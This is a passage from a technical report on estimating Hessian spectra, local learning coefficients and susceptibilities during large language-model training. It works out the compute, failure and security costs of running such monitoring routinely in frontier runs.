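In mixture-of-experts models, the shift in weights can also make a token change experts. The gradient then jumps, and the formula divides the jump by 2ε. A smaller ε makes such changes rarer but magnifies each one in proportion, so the error doesn't go away. Developers could record the router's choices at the original weights and replay them in both passes. The result would then agree with the double backward pass, which also treats those choices as fixed.

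### Storing the Lanczos vectors

The Lanczos vectors would all be perpendicular in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors accumulate until they no longer are, and the algorithm then finds eigenvalues it has already found. Numerical analysts call these repeats ghosts. Reorthogonalisation prevents them by removing from each new vector any component along the earlier ones, which requires storing all the earlier vectors.

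For a model with 10¹² parameters, one vector of 32-bit numbers takes 4 terabytes, so 32 vectors take 128 terabytes, enough to fill 1,600 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the model itself. Splitting the vectors across 10,000 GPUs would take 12.8 gigabytes per GPU, which is possible but awkward in a run that already uses most of the memory. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs to store 1,200 vectors for a model with only 168 million parameters.

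Storing the vectors in 16 bits halves the total. Granziol and Juarev saw little difference on Pythia-160M, but Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with a different 16-bit format and went back to 32 bits. The format may explain the disagreement, as may the length of the run, since errors have more time to build up over 1,200 steps.

The other option is to skip reorthogonalisation and store only the current vector, the previous one and the new product, which take 12 terabytes in the example. Meterez and colleagues found that accuracy had deteriorated by about step 100. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Granziol saw several ghosts within 25 steps, though the range and general shape of the spectrum survived. He recommends fewer than 20 steps. Skipping reorthogonalisation is good enough for measuring the sharpness, but a monitor that counted large eigenvalues would count some of them twice.

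### The largest published spectra

The largest language model with a published Hessian spectrum appears to be OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev measured its spectrum on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 64 tokens. They took ten Lanczos steps with ε = 0.0001 and no reorthogonalisation. In their comparison of methods, they list their own at a scale above 10¹² parameters, but they report no spectrum for a model that large.

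This run shows that the computation is possible, but the curve deserves little trust. Ten steps resolve only the largest eigenvalues, and 64 tokens leave out any curvature that depends on longer contexts. At this value of ε, most weights would also not change if they were stored in 32 bits. Granziol and Juarev say they see no obvious artefacts of low precision, but they call the plot only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model.

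*HessFormer* set the previous record for model size with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. The paper used double backward passes and ten Lanczos steps on eight GPUs. On a quarter of WikiText-2, the eigenvalues ran from −82,222 to 21,408. The two most negative eigenvalues were within about 1% of each other, both there and on a set of news articles, so some may be ghosts, which are false duplicates caused by rounding error.

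Both large models had very large negative eigenvalues. Taken literally, these mean that the loss of a finished model still curves steeply downward in some directions, which Granziol calls strange. The amount of data used may partly explain this, because, as Cai and colleagues point out, the lowest eigenvalue on a small batch is on average below that of the whole dataset. They corrected for this by drawing fresh batches during the iteration. In their much smaller models, negative curvature after warmup was at most a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature.

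Granziol's results for Pythia-12B only partly fit this account. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when the sample of the model's own training data grew, but they remained on Wikipedia text. Meterez and colleagues, who used 10 million tokens per product, found negative eigenvalues at least as large in magnitude as the positive ones in the preconditioned Hessian of models trained with medium and large batches. A monitor should therefore use the same data for every reading, and an alarm based on negative curvature would be premature.

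Each of the two record spectra is a single measurement of a finished model, so neither provides evidence of how the spectrum changes during a large run.

### Smaller matrices

Estimating the spectrum of one layer needs much shorter vectors. If a trillion-parameter model has 100 equal layers, 32 vectors take 1.28 terabytes for one layer, compared with 128 terabytes for the whole model. The method sets v to zero outside the layer and keeps only that layer's part of the result, so it leaves out all curvature that involves two layers at once.

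Granziol and Juarev tested how much this omits. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared each layer's part of the full product with the product from that layer alone. The difference was 94% as long as the full product, and the cosine of the angle between the two was 0.31, so the layer's own curvature accounted for only about a tenth of the squared length. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the figures were 121% and almost zero. For exact products with a random vector, the squares of the two figures should add up to about one. They do for the Qwen model but add up to about 1.5 for the coding model, which suggests numerical noise affected the second test.

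The first result is a problem for rebuilding the full spectrum from the spectra of individual layers. It matters less for monitoring, because a layer's spectrum correctly describes how the loss curves when only that layer's weights change. A new attention mechanism might even be easier to see in a layer's spectrum than in the whole model's. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* takes this approach with the Fisher information of single components in Pythia-1B.

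Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix also simplifies the computation. The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the weights, and a second term that comes from the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the Gauss-Newton matrix by a vector v requires no second derivatives of the network. One computes how the outputs change along v, multiplies that change by the curvature of the loss at each prediction, and runs an ordinary backward pass. For next-token prediction, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix.

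The Gauss-Newton matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, so all the Lanczos steps go toward estimating positive ones, and Meterez and colleagues got narrower error bands for it. Its largest eigenvalues agreed with the Hessian's at every batch size they tried without Adam's rescaling, but with the rescaling they no longer agreed at the largest batch sizes, where the Hessian had extreme eigenvalues of both signs. The Gauss-Newton matrix looks like the better choice for most monitoring purposes, although it can't detect negative curvature.

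### What the optimizer already stores

Adam's rescaling relies on the second moment, a running average of each weight's squared gradient:

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

The optimizer's running average of squared gradients, s, is already in memory, split across the chips in the same way as the weights. When the average gradient is small compared with its noise, multiplying s by the number of examples in a batch gives a rough diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Summing that diagonal gives a rough trace, which takes about one addition per weight and requires each chip to send one number. With β₂ at 0.95, s covers about the last 20 steps, so the estimate is up to date.

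The approximation can be inaccurate because Adam uses the tokens that actually came next, while the Fisher information averages over the model's own predictions. The two agree only if those predictions are well calibrated. The estimate also depends on the batch size.

More seriously, a diagonal can miss the sharpness entirely. If the valley is rotated by 45 degrees, its Hessian becomes the matrix T from the Lanczos example, with 51 twice on the diagonal. The diagonal still sums to 102, but its entries don't show that the curvature is 100 in one direction and only 2 in the other.

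Rescaling the Hessian by second moments can also give misleading results. A rare token gets no gradient while it is absent, so its second moments shrink towards zero, and dividing by them produces very large curvature when the token returns. Meterez and colleagues saw this in their stability simulations and had to remove the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme values. Neurons that have almost stopped firing could have the same effect. A jump in preconditioned sharpness may therefore come from a few nearly unused weights.

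Shampoo-type optimizers retain some information about how weights act together, which Adam's diagonal does not. For a weight matrix with gradient G, they keep running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. Multiplying each eigenvalue of the first by each eigenvalue of the second, and dividing by the trace of the first, gives an approximate Fisher spectrum for that layer. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two averages have 34 million entries in total, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in the layer's full Fisher matrix. The approximation assumes that the pattern across rows is independent of the pattern across columns, and it omits interactions between layers.

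This method requires an optimizer that stores second moments of the gradients. Muon in its basic form stores only a running average of the gradients, so a developer that uses it for the main weight matrices has no stored second moments for them.

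## Estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling nearby weights

The standard method for estimating the LLC repeatedly adds random noise to the weights while keeping them near the checkpoint, and records the average rise in loss. It requires no second derivatives.

### Two small examples

Near a minimum w*, the weights with loss within ε of the loss at w* occupy a volume V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ, in the notation of Lau and colleagues. Here c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

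For the bowl u² + v², the weights within the tolerance fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, as in the earlier valley.

The loss (u + v)² also has two weights, but it is zero along the line v = −u. The weights within the tolerance form a strip of width √(2ε) around that line. Within a fixed distance r of the origin, the strip's area is about 2r√(2ε), which is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Halving the tolerance removes half of the disc's area but only 29% of the strip's. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance halves, which is one bit for the bowl and half a bit for the strip.

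### From volume to an average rise in loss

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly for a model with billions of weights. One can, however, draw weights at random with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ[L(w) − L(w*)])

where n is the number of data points and β is called the inverse temperature. A larger nβ concentrates the draws where the loss is low. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the volume available at a rise of exactly ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), so the average rise is

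∫ε^λ e^(−nβε) dε / ∫ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε) dε = λ/nβ

Multiplying by nβ gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ × [average of L(w) over the draws − L(w*)]

With nβ at 100, draws from the bowl have an average loss of 0.01, which gives λ̂ = 1. Draws from the strip have an average loss of 0.005, which gives λ̂ = ½.

Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from Watanabe's theory. The negative logarithm of the total probability near w* is approximately nL(w*) + λ log n, and Watanabe proved that the average of nL(w) at β = 1/log n has the same leading terms. Subtracting nL(w*) and dividing by log n leaves λ.

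Draws can move along the line v = −u indefinitely without raising the loss, and in a real model they could reach a different minimum. The method therefore multiplies the probability by exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2), which pulls the draws back towards the checkpoint. A larger localisation strength γ makes this pull stronger.

### The sampler and its settings

The draws come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at the checkpoint and repeats

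w ← w − (δ/2)[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] + √δ z

where δ is the step size, g is the gradient on a fresh batch and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Without the pull and the noise, this would be ordinary gradient descent. The forward pass that produces g also gives the loss for the average.

Lau and colleagues found that the step size, δ, was the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights do not spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the chain (the sequence of draws) overflow. They recommend computing an acceptance probability, borrowed from a sampler that rejects inaccurate steps, and tuning δ until this probability averages 0.90 to 0.95. Their written instructions mistakenly say to increase δ when the probability is too low, when it should be decreased.

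A chain needs time to spread out before its losses are representative. Lau and colleagues advise discarding everything before the loss levels off. Running several chains reduces the random error and helps reveal a chain that has not settled.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ keeps sampling more local and reduces bias, but the weights move less and the estimate becomes noisier. If nβ is too small, the chain can cross into another basin. The localisation strength poses a similar problem, because a strong pull can overwhelm the loss gradient.

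A short calculation shows what a strong pull does. In a direction where the loss is quadratic with curvature h, a chain that has settled contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is nearly ½ when h is well above γ/nβ and nearly zero when h is well below it. In practice, then, the estimate is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, whereas the true LLC counts every direction with any positive curvature. If a lower learning rate lets the curvature rise, more directions pass the threshold, and the estimate can increase without any new mechanism in the model.

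Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC in ResNet18, a small image classifier. They interpret this to mean that these settings favour simpler networks, which may be right. For a monitoring team, the learning-rate schedule therefore also makes LLC readings harder to interpret.

### From deep linear networks to 9 billion parameters

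The best evidence that the estimator works comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Miki Aoyagi derived exact learning coefficients for them, and Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. At the largest size, they ran the sampler for 50,000 steps and used only the last 10%. *From Global to Local* compared samplers on similar networks, and the most accurate ones rescaled each weight's step by its recent gradients, much as Adam does.

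*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) has the widest sweep of language models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Each estimate used 4 chains, with 200 steps for models below 1 billion parameters and 100 for the rest. They kept nβ at 30 and γ at 300 but reduced the step size from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

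The LLC rose smoothly during training in every model above 70 million parameters. This is discouraging for detecting stage boundaries, although the sweep may have started too late to catch them. By step 2,000 a Pythia model has seen about 4 billion tokens, while the two-layer model described earlier had formed its induction heads after about 1.7 billion. Pythia-14M had an unusually large estimate at step 90,000, which Urdshals and colleagues attribute to instability in the original training run.

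Urdshals and colleagues also compared the LLC with how well each checkpoint withstood compression. They rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, that number increased almost linearly with the LLC (R² of at least 0.98). This is a useful check, but weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because both quantities increase during training. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, as they point out.

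The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues call these absolute values unrealistic. With nβ at 30, an estimate of 100 means that the draws' loss averages 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's, so they are badly damaged models rather than close neighbours. Urdshals and colleagues expect comparisons within one model to remain valid if the settings stay fixed, but describe this as a hypothesis.

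The largest model in published sampling work appears to be a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the quality of responses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained it from Gemma 2 9B on pairs of better and worse responses. They sampled nearby weights to estimate how each training pair affected the model's bias towards long, heavily formatted responses. Reweighting the pairs and retraining raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on test cases where judging by style would give the wrong answer. The same reweighting also worked on a 27-billion-parameter model, but Wang and colleagues did not sample that model.

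The estimation took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and most of that time probably did not go to sampling. Sampling four chains of 3,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step, takes as much compute as about 580,000 forward passes on single pairs. Evaluating 400 draws on all 74,508 training pairs takes nearly 30 million forward passes. If the 2,000 hours included that full evaluation, sampling accounted for only about 2% of the compute, and the other 98% was not necessary for estimating the LLC.

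The table compares these studies' settings with those that *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* used for all of Pythia-1B.

| Model | Step size δ | nβ | γ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network, 100M | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 72,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Pythia-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.77 | 0.1 | 210 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 100 |
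| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 50,000 | 3,000 |

The two Pythia chains are hundreds of times shorter than those in the experiment that established the estimator's accuracy. In Pythia-1B, the pull would need about 4 million steps to take full effect in a flat direction. A chain that stops this early has mostly accumulated noise, with a variance of about δt per weight after t steps. If the loss is roughly quadratic over that distance, the estimate is about ½nβδt times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This would make it a curvature statistic, the kind that missed most of the stage boundaries in the small regression network.

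### Readings for single components and kinds of data

To estimate a refined LLC, researchers let the sampler change only one part of the model, such as an attention head, and keep all other weights fixed. They can also measure the loss on only one kind of data, such as code. In a two-layer attention-only model, researchers used refined LLCs to distinguish heads as they took on different roles during training, which led them to a previously unknown circuit for common multi-token sequences.

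Estimating the LLC separately for each component helps monitoring by showing where a change occurred. A change in one head out of thousands has little effect on the whole model's LLC, but it could clearly bend that head's own curve. The disadvantage is that this takes many estimates. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports 49,588 estimates from Pythia-1B on two artificial bracket-matching tasks, covering single heads, feed-forward blocks, layers and the whole model. Each component needs its own chains, and every step still runs a forward pass through the entire model. The paper averages over all the updates, including the early ones that Lau and colleagues recommend discarding.

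Susceptibilities connect components to data. A susceptibility estimates how a component would respond if one token in one context became slightly more common in the training data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, define it as

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss and φ is a quantity tied to the component, such as the rise in loss when only its weights move. The covariance is taken over the draws.

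Suppose one draw of a head's weights raises the average loss by 0.1 and puts the token's loss 0.5 above the average. A second draw raises the average loss by 0.3 and puts the token's loss 0.9 above it. The covariance is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Disturbing the head raises this token's loss more than the average token's, which suggests the head helps predict it.

The same draws can be reused for any number of tokens, though each text requires a forward pass. *Structural Inference* (2025) evaluated about 164,000 tokens per dataset in a 3-million-parameter model, and its susceptibilities linked repeated sequences in the data to the heads of the induction circuit. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and grouped tokens that affected the heads in similar ways. They found 510 interpretable clusters, including sentence openings, variable names in mathematics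 and brackets in function calls. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking a model's activations into interpretable parts. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

According to Gordon and colleagues' theory, the response to a pattern should stay near zero until the model develops structure for it, and earlier work on very small models found that responses grew in this way. If this holds in large models, a monitoring team could learn both that a head had changed and which text it now helped to predict, which would be much more useful than a bend in a single curve. However, the clusters in Pythia-14M came from a trained model, and a team would have to choose its probe texts before knowing what the model was about to learn.

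### Sampling on a sharded model

SGLD suits large training systems much better than Hessian-vector products because, like the difference of two gradients, it needs only ordinary training passes. Each chip updates its own slice of the weights. Different slices need independent noise, but chips that hold copies of the same slice must add identical noise, or the copies will drift apart.

The sampler needs a second copy of the weights because it uses w* to compute the pull at every step. For a model with 10¹² parameters, this copy takes 4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, and the running average in an adaptive sampler takes another 4. Spread over 10,000 GPUs, the two take 0.8 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 12.8 for the 32 Lanczos vectors in the earlier example. If the sampler runs on the training chips, the team can restore the weights from the saved copy afterwards. The team could also load a checkpoint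 on separate chips and let training continue.

Rounding matters less here than it does when subtracting two gradients. With a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the noise moves a weight by about 0.0017 per step before any rescaling, well above the gap of 10⁻⁴ between adjacent 16-bit values near 0.02. In a mixture-of-experts model, the recorded losses would also include the effect of tokens changing experts, although the gradients that guide the chain would not. The results on Pythia and Gemma 2 don't test this, because those models are not mixtures of experts.

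### Could it run unattended?

Software could produce a reading at every checkpoint without human help, but choosing the settings still takes human judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual practice, which is to try combinations of step size, nβ and γ on several checkpoints and inspect plots of the loss along each chain to find one combination that is stable at every checkpoint. During a live run, the later checkpoints do not exist yet, so the settings cannot be tested on them in advance.

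Lau and colleagues' work on ResNet18 comes closest to an unattended run. They calibrated the sampler once for each set of experiments and applied the same settings to every checkpoint. They removed by hand the few chains that diverged or gave negative estimates. Any checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can give a negative estimate, because if it is not at a minimum, the sampler's gradient term continues to train the model and may reach a lower loss.

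Some of the checks would be easy to automate. A program could reject chains that overflow, disagree with each other or have a loss that is still rising. It could also compute the acceptance probability about every twenty steps, as Lau and colleagues suggest. They also propose that μ-parameterisation, a method for scaling model settings with width, might reduce the need to retune the step size for each model size.

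An LLC estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues note that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that never disappears, and that the usual convergence proofs rely on assumptions that degenerate loss surfaces probably violate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calibrated its sampler on a deep linear network whose LLC was known, but no large language model has a known LLC to calibrate against. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), which studies models with two parameters, warns that without a known value it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged.

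If the settings fail partway through a run and the team retunes them, the new readings are no longer comparable with the old ones, and the change can look like a stage boundary. The team would have to remeasure its earlier saved checkpoints with the new settings and recalibrate any alarm rule based on the old curve.

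## What routine measurement would cost in a frontier run

The compute cost of monitoring depends on how much work goes into each reading and how often the team takes one. A training step takes as much compute as three forward passes, so one formula covers every estimator:

overhead = (cost of one reading, in training steps) / (training steps between readings)

A reading with F forward passes and G gradient evaluations takes as much compute as f × (F/3 + G) training steps, where f is the share of the training batch the reading uses. The figures in the table are for one reading every 1,000 steps. With the 25-million-token batches of Nemotron 3 Super, that is one reading every 25 billion tokens, which is also how often NVIDIA saved checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

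| Estimator | Work per reading | f | Cost in steps | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness, full batch | 6 forward passes | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Critical sharpness, small batch | 6 forward passes | 1/16 | 0.125 | 0.013% |
| Random noise, 10 samples | 11 forward passes | 1/16 | 0.23 | 0.023% |
| Largest eigenvalue, 20 products | 40 gradients | 1/64 | 0.63 | 0.06% |
| Spectrum, 4 vectors × 32 Lanczos steps | 256 gradients | 1/64 | 4 | 0.4% |
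| LLC, 4 chains × 100 steps | 400 gradients | 1/64 | 6.25 | 0.6% |
| LLC of 1,000 attention heads, one by one | 400,000 gradients | 1/64 | 6,250 | 625% |

The eigenvalue and spectrum rows assume that each Hessian-vector product is computed from the difference of two gradients. Measuring critical sharpness on full batches every 100 steps would take 2% of the run's compute, which is a lot for a number that usually changes slowly. Summing the second moments that Adam already stores takes almost no compute.

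Component-level readings are the exception to these low figures. Measuring 1,000 heads separately at every checkpoint would take more than six times as much compute as the training run. Measuring ten would take about 6% of the run's compute, so a team would have to guess in advance which heads to watch.

The overhead also depends heavily on f. One sixty-fourth of a 25-million-token batch is about 390,000 tokens, six times what Urdshals and colleagues used per sampling step for the LLC of Pythia models. With the 10 million tokens per product that Meterez and colleagues used, the spectrum in the table would take as much compute as 102 training steps, and the overhead would be 10%.

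### A check against measured time

Urdshals and colleagues needed 3.5 H200-hours for one LLC estimate of Pythia-6.9B. At that rate, measuring all 154 released checkpoints would take 539 H200-hours. Training the model on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.24 × 10²² operations, and an H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If training reaches 40% of that peak, it takes roughly 8,700 H200-hours, so the measurements would add about 6%.

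The formula gives a much lower figure. Each sampling step used 65,536 tokens, 1/32 of Pythia's training batch, so 400 of them use as much compute as 12.5 training steps. The 154 checkpoints are on average 929 steps apart, so the overhead is 1.3%. The measured time is therefore almost five times what the formula predicts, and the sampler must have run at about 9% of the chip's peak. The software may explain part of this gap, because Urdshals and colleagues built theirs on TransformerLens, an interpretability research library designed more for access to a model's internals than for speed.

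A developer that reused its own training code could probably do better. Until one does, it would be sensible to budget for five times the table's LLC figure.

### Longer runs and longer chains

The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, since a larger model makes training and measurement more expensive by the same factor. That leaves

share of compute = (readings × gradients per reading × tokens per gradient) / training tokens

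154 readings of the Pythia type amount to about 4 billion tokens. That is 1.3% of a training run of 300 billion tokens, but only 0.016% of one with 25 trillion, or 0.07% at the speed Urdshals and colleagues achieved.

The share falls only if the number of readings stays fixed. If a team measures every 1,000 steps however long the run lasts, the share stays constant. Measuring less often saves compute, but the team could miss a change that begins and ends between two readings.

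The 0.016% figure also depends on keeping the chains short, and there is little evidence that short chains are enough. Urdshals and colleagues used much smaller sampling steps for larger models, so a chain in the largest Pythia model would need about 67,000 steps instead of 100 for each weight to spread as far as in the smallest. That would raise the figure to about 11%. Large models probably need less spread per weight, because noise in billions of weights does more damage than noise in millions, but nobody has established how much is enough.

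Choosing the settings also takes compute. Testing every combination of five values for each of three settings on four checkpoints takes 500 estimates, half as many as a million-step run needs for a reading every 1,000 steps. This adds about 0.3% to the run's compute. Remeasuring the first half of the run after changing the settings adds another 0.3%.

### The bill at 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. The forum page *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan's post as saying that many used "considerably less" and cites a clarification that the figure includes later training such as reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

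A budget of 10²⁶ operations is enough to train a model with 670 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. That is about 8,000 times the compute used for Pythia-6.9B, and it would take about 70 million GPU-hours on H200s running at 40% of peak.

Taking three readings every 1,000 steps (critical sharpness on a sixteenth of the batch, a spectrum and an LLC) would add about 1%, or 730,000 GPU-hours, to the run. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.5 million. If the spectrum and the LLC both ran as slowly as the Pythia estimates, the total would be nearly $7 million.

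Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $4.5 million an hour, so even the higher estimate equals about an hour and a half of that spending. Price alone would not stop a frontier developer from making these measurements routinely.

### Measuring inside the run

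The simplest arrangement is to pause training on every chip, take the reading on those same chips, and then resume. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gives an average step time of about 20 seconds. At that speed, an LLC reading equivalent to 6.25 training steps would pause the run for about two minutes.

That assumes the chips work as efficiently on a sixty-fourth of a batch as on a full one, which is unlikely. A sampling step would ideally take 0.3 seconds, but the chips have to exchange whole layers over the network however few tokens they process. If this kept each step at 2 seconds, 400 steps run one after another would take 800 seconds, an overhead of 4%. Running the four chains at the same time, each on a quarter of the cluster, would bring the overhead back to 1%. Meta's setup would suit this, because it divides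 the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of GPUs, each holding a complete copy of the model.

Changing the software configuration to take a measurement could also be slow. Salpekar and colleagues found that the first step after a restart takes several minutes, partly because the system has to compile code and load data. A measurement that needed 32-bit passes or different memory settings might cause some of the same delay each time. Critical sharpness avoids most of this delay by using the forward pass that training already runs.

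A failed reading may waste more compute than a successful one uses. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, counts repeating lost steps as wasted work, on top of the time to restart. Meta's system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, so a crash at a random moment loses 50 steps on average. A full restart at 100,000 GPUs takes 10 minutes, enough time for another 30 steps. If one reading in 100 crashed the run, the expected loss would be 0.8 steps per reading, over six times the compute needed to measure critical sharpness on a sixteenth of the batch. Taking each reading right after a save would avoid most of the repeated work and reduce the expected loss to about 0.3 steps.

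Measurement could also damage the model, because all of these methods except reading the optimizer's stored averages move the weights and must put them back exactly. Salpekar and colleagues describe a hardware fault that corrupted 32 parameters out of 2 trillion, and report that investigating such numerical problems took from several hours to several days. A bug in the restore code could be just as hard to find. Developers could guard against it by keeping an untouched copy of the weights and comparing checksums before training resumes.

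### Measuring copies on a separate cluster

The alternative is to let training continue and measure saved checkpoints on separate machines. This takes about the same total compute, but it does not lengthen the run, and a crash in the measurement code does not affect training. Developers already save checkpoints to recover from failures.

For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the 16-bit weights take up 4 terabytes, while the 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages together take up 24 terabytes. Transferring the smaller file over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 5 minutes, and transferring the larger one takes about half an hour.

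Critical sharpness takes much more compute to measure if checkpoints are saved without the optimizer's averages. Kalra and colleagues had to rebuild these averages for OLMo-2 7B, and by the formula, measuring each checkpoint took as much compute as about 6.7 full training steps. That is as much as an LLC estimate and over 50 times as much as a small-batch measurement during the run.

The bigger drawback is delay. The second cluster needs about 625 GPUs at the same efficiency, or about 2,900 at the speed measured on Pythia, to keep up with LLC readings every 1,000 steps from a run on 100,000 GPUs. At that size, it finishes each reading only after the run has trained for another 1,000 steps, which takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds per step. Ten times as many GPUs would cut the wait to about half an hour but would sit idle 90% of the time unless they had other work.

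A second cluster also needs its own working configuration. Splitting a model over 625 GPUs is a different engineering problem from splitting it over 100,000, and engineers have to apply every change to the model code on both clusters. If the clusters use different chips or number formats, their readings may not be comparable.

Copying checkpoints to a second cluster also creates a security problem. A nearly finished checkpoint is worth almost as much to a thief as the final model, and it has had no safety training. Each additional cluster that holds the weights gives an attacker another target and probably gives more employees access. A lab could limit the risk by keeping the second cluster inside the same secured facility, deleting each copy after use and exporting only the measurements.

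Critical sharpness should be measured inside the run, because the update direction is already in memory and the stall lasts a few seconds. The LLC and the spectrum take minutes and are more likely to go wrong, so measuring them on copies makes more sense, provided nobody needs the results immediately.

### Compared with what developers already lose and spend

Large runs already lose more than 1% of their time to hardware failures. *MoFa* (2025) defines the effective time ratio as the share of a run's duration left for training after initialisation, fault recovery and checkpoint saving. Pauses for measurement would also lower this ratio.

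*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects figures for two earlier runs. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and ByteDance's ByteRobust system detected over 44,000 failures in three months. Salpekar and colleagues provide the figures for larger clusters.

| Run | GPUs | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, with ByteRobust | 9,600 | 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% |
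| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, whole cluster restarts after a failure | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, only the affected group restarts | about 100,000 | 80% |

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stalls the run for 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, go to training. Their new method reduces the stall to about 3 minutes. Failure rates vary widely with hardware and scale. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between hardware failures.

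On 100,000 H200s, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days without interruptions, 37 days at 80% effective time and 66 days at 44%. A 1% measurement overhead would add about 7 hours to the 29 days, which is small next to the time lost to interruptions at that scale. But on a cluster like ByteDance's, where all other interruptions together take 3% of the time, engineers would notice another 1%.

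Failures this frequent are also a reason to avoid long readings inside the run. A two-minute LLC reading would have about an 11% chance of being interrupted, and an 800-second one about a 50% chance.

Developers also use compute on repeated experiments. The OLMo-2 7B results that Kalra and colleagues used came from three mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each. The second and third runs together used 2.5% as many tokens as pretraining, which is more than twice the overhead of the three monitoring statistics.

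The compute used for evaluations is harder to estimate because developers seldom publish it. By the same count as before, running a checkpoint on 10,000 test questions of 1,000 tokens each takes about as much compute as 0.13 training steps, which is close to one small-batch measurement of critical sharpness. Generating answers token by token uses the chips less efficiently, so the actual figure is higher.

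The nearest published figure is Anthropic's estimate that all its safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If the research and development total includes large pretraining runs, 1% of one run's compute would be at most a sixth of the compute used for safety work. That week may not be typical, and the 6% covers much more than evaluations.

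### Engineering labour

Compute may be the smaller part of the cost. Someone has to write the measurement code, keep it working as the training system changes, tune the sampler and look into strange readings. A few experienced engineers working on this for a year could easily cost more than the $1.5 million of compute.

Meta's fault-finding tool is an example of monitoring that needs little attention once it works. It collects tracing data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, uses less than 1 megabyte of memory per GPU and does not slow training. When Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults to test it, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Nobody can run an equivalent test for structural statistics yet, because it would require large models with known internal changes at known times.

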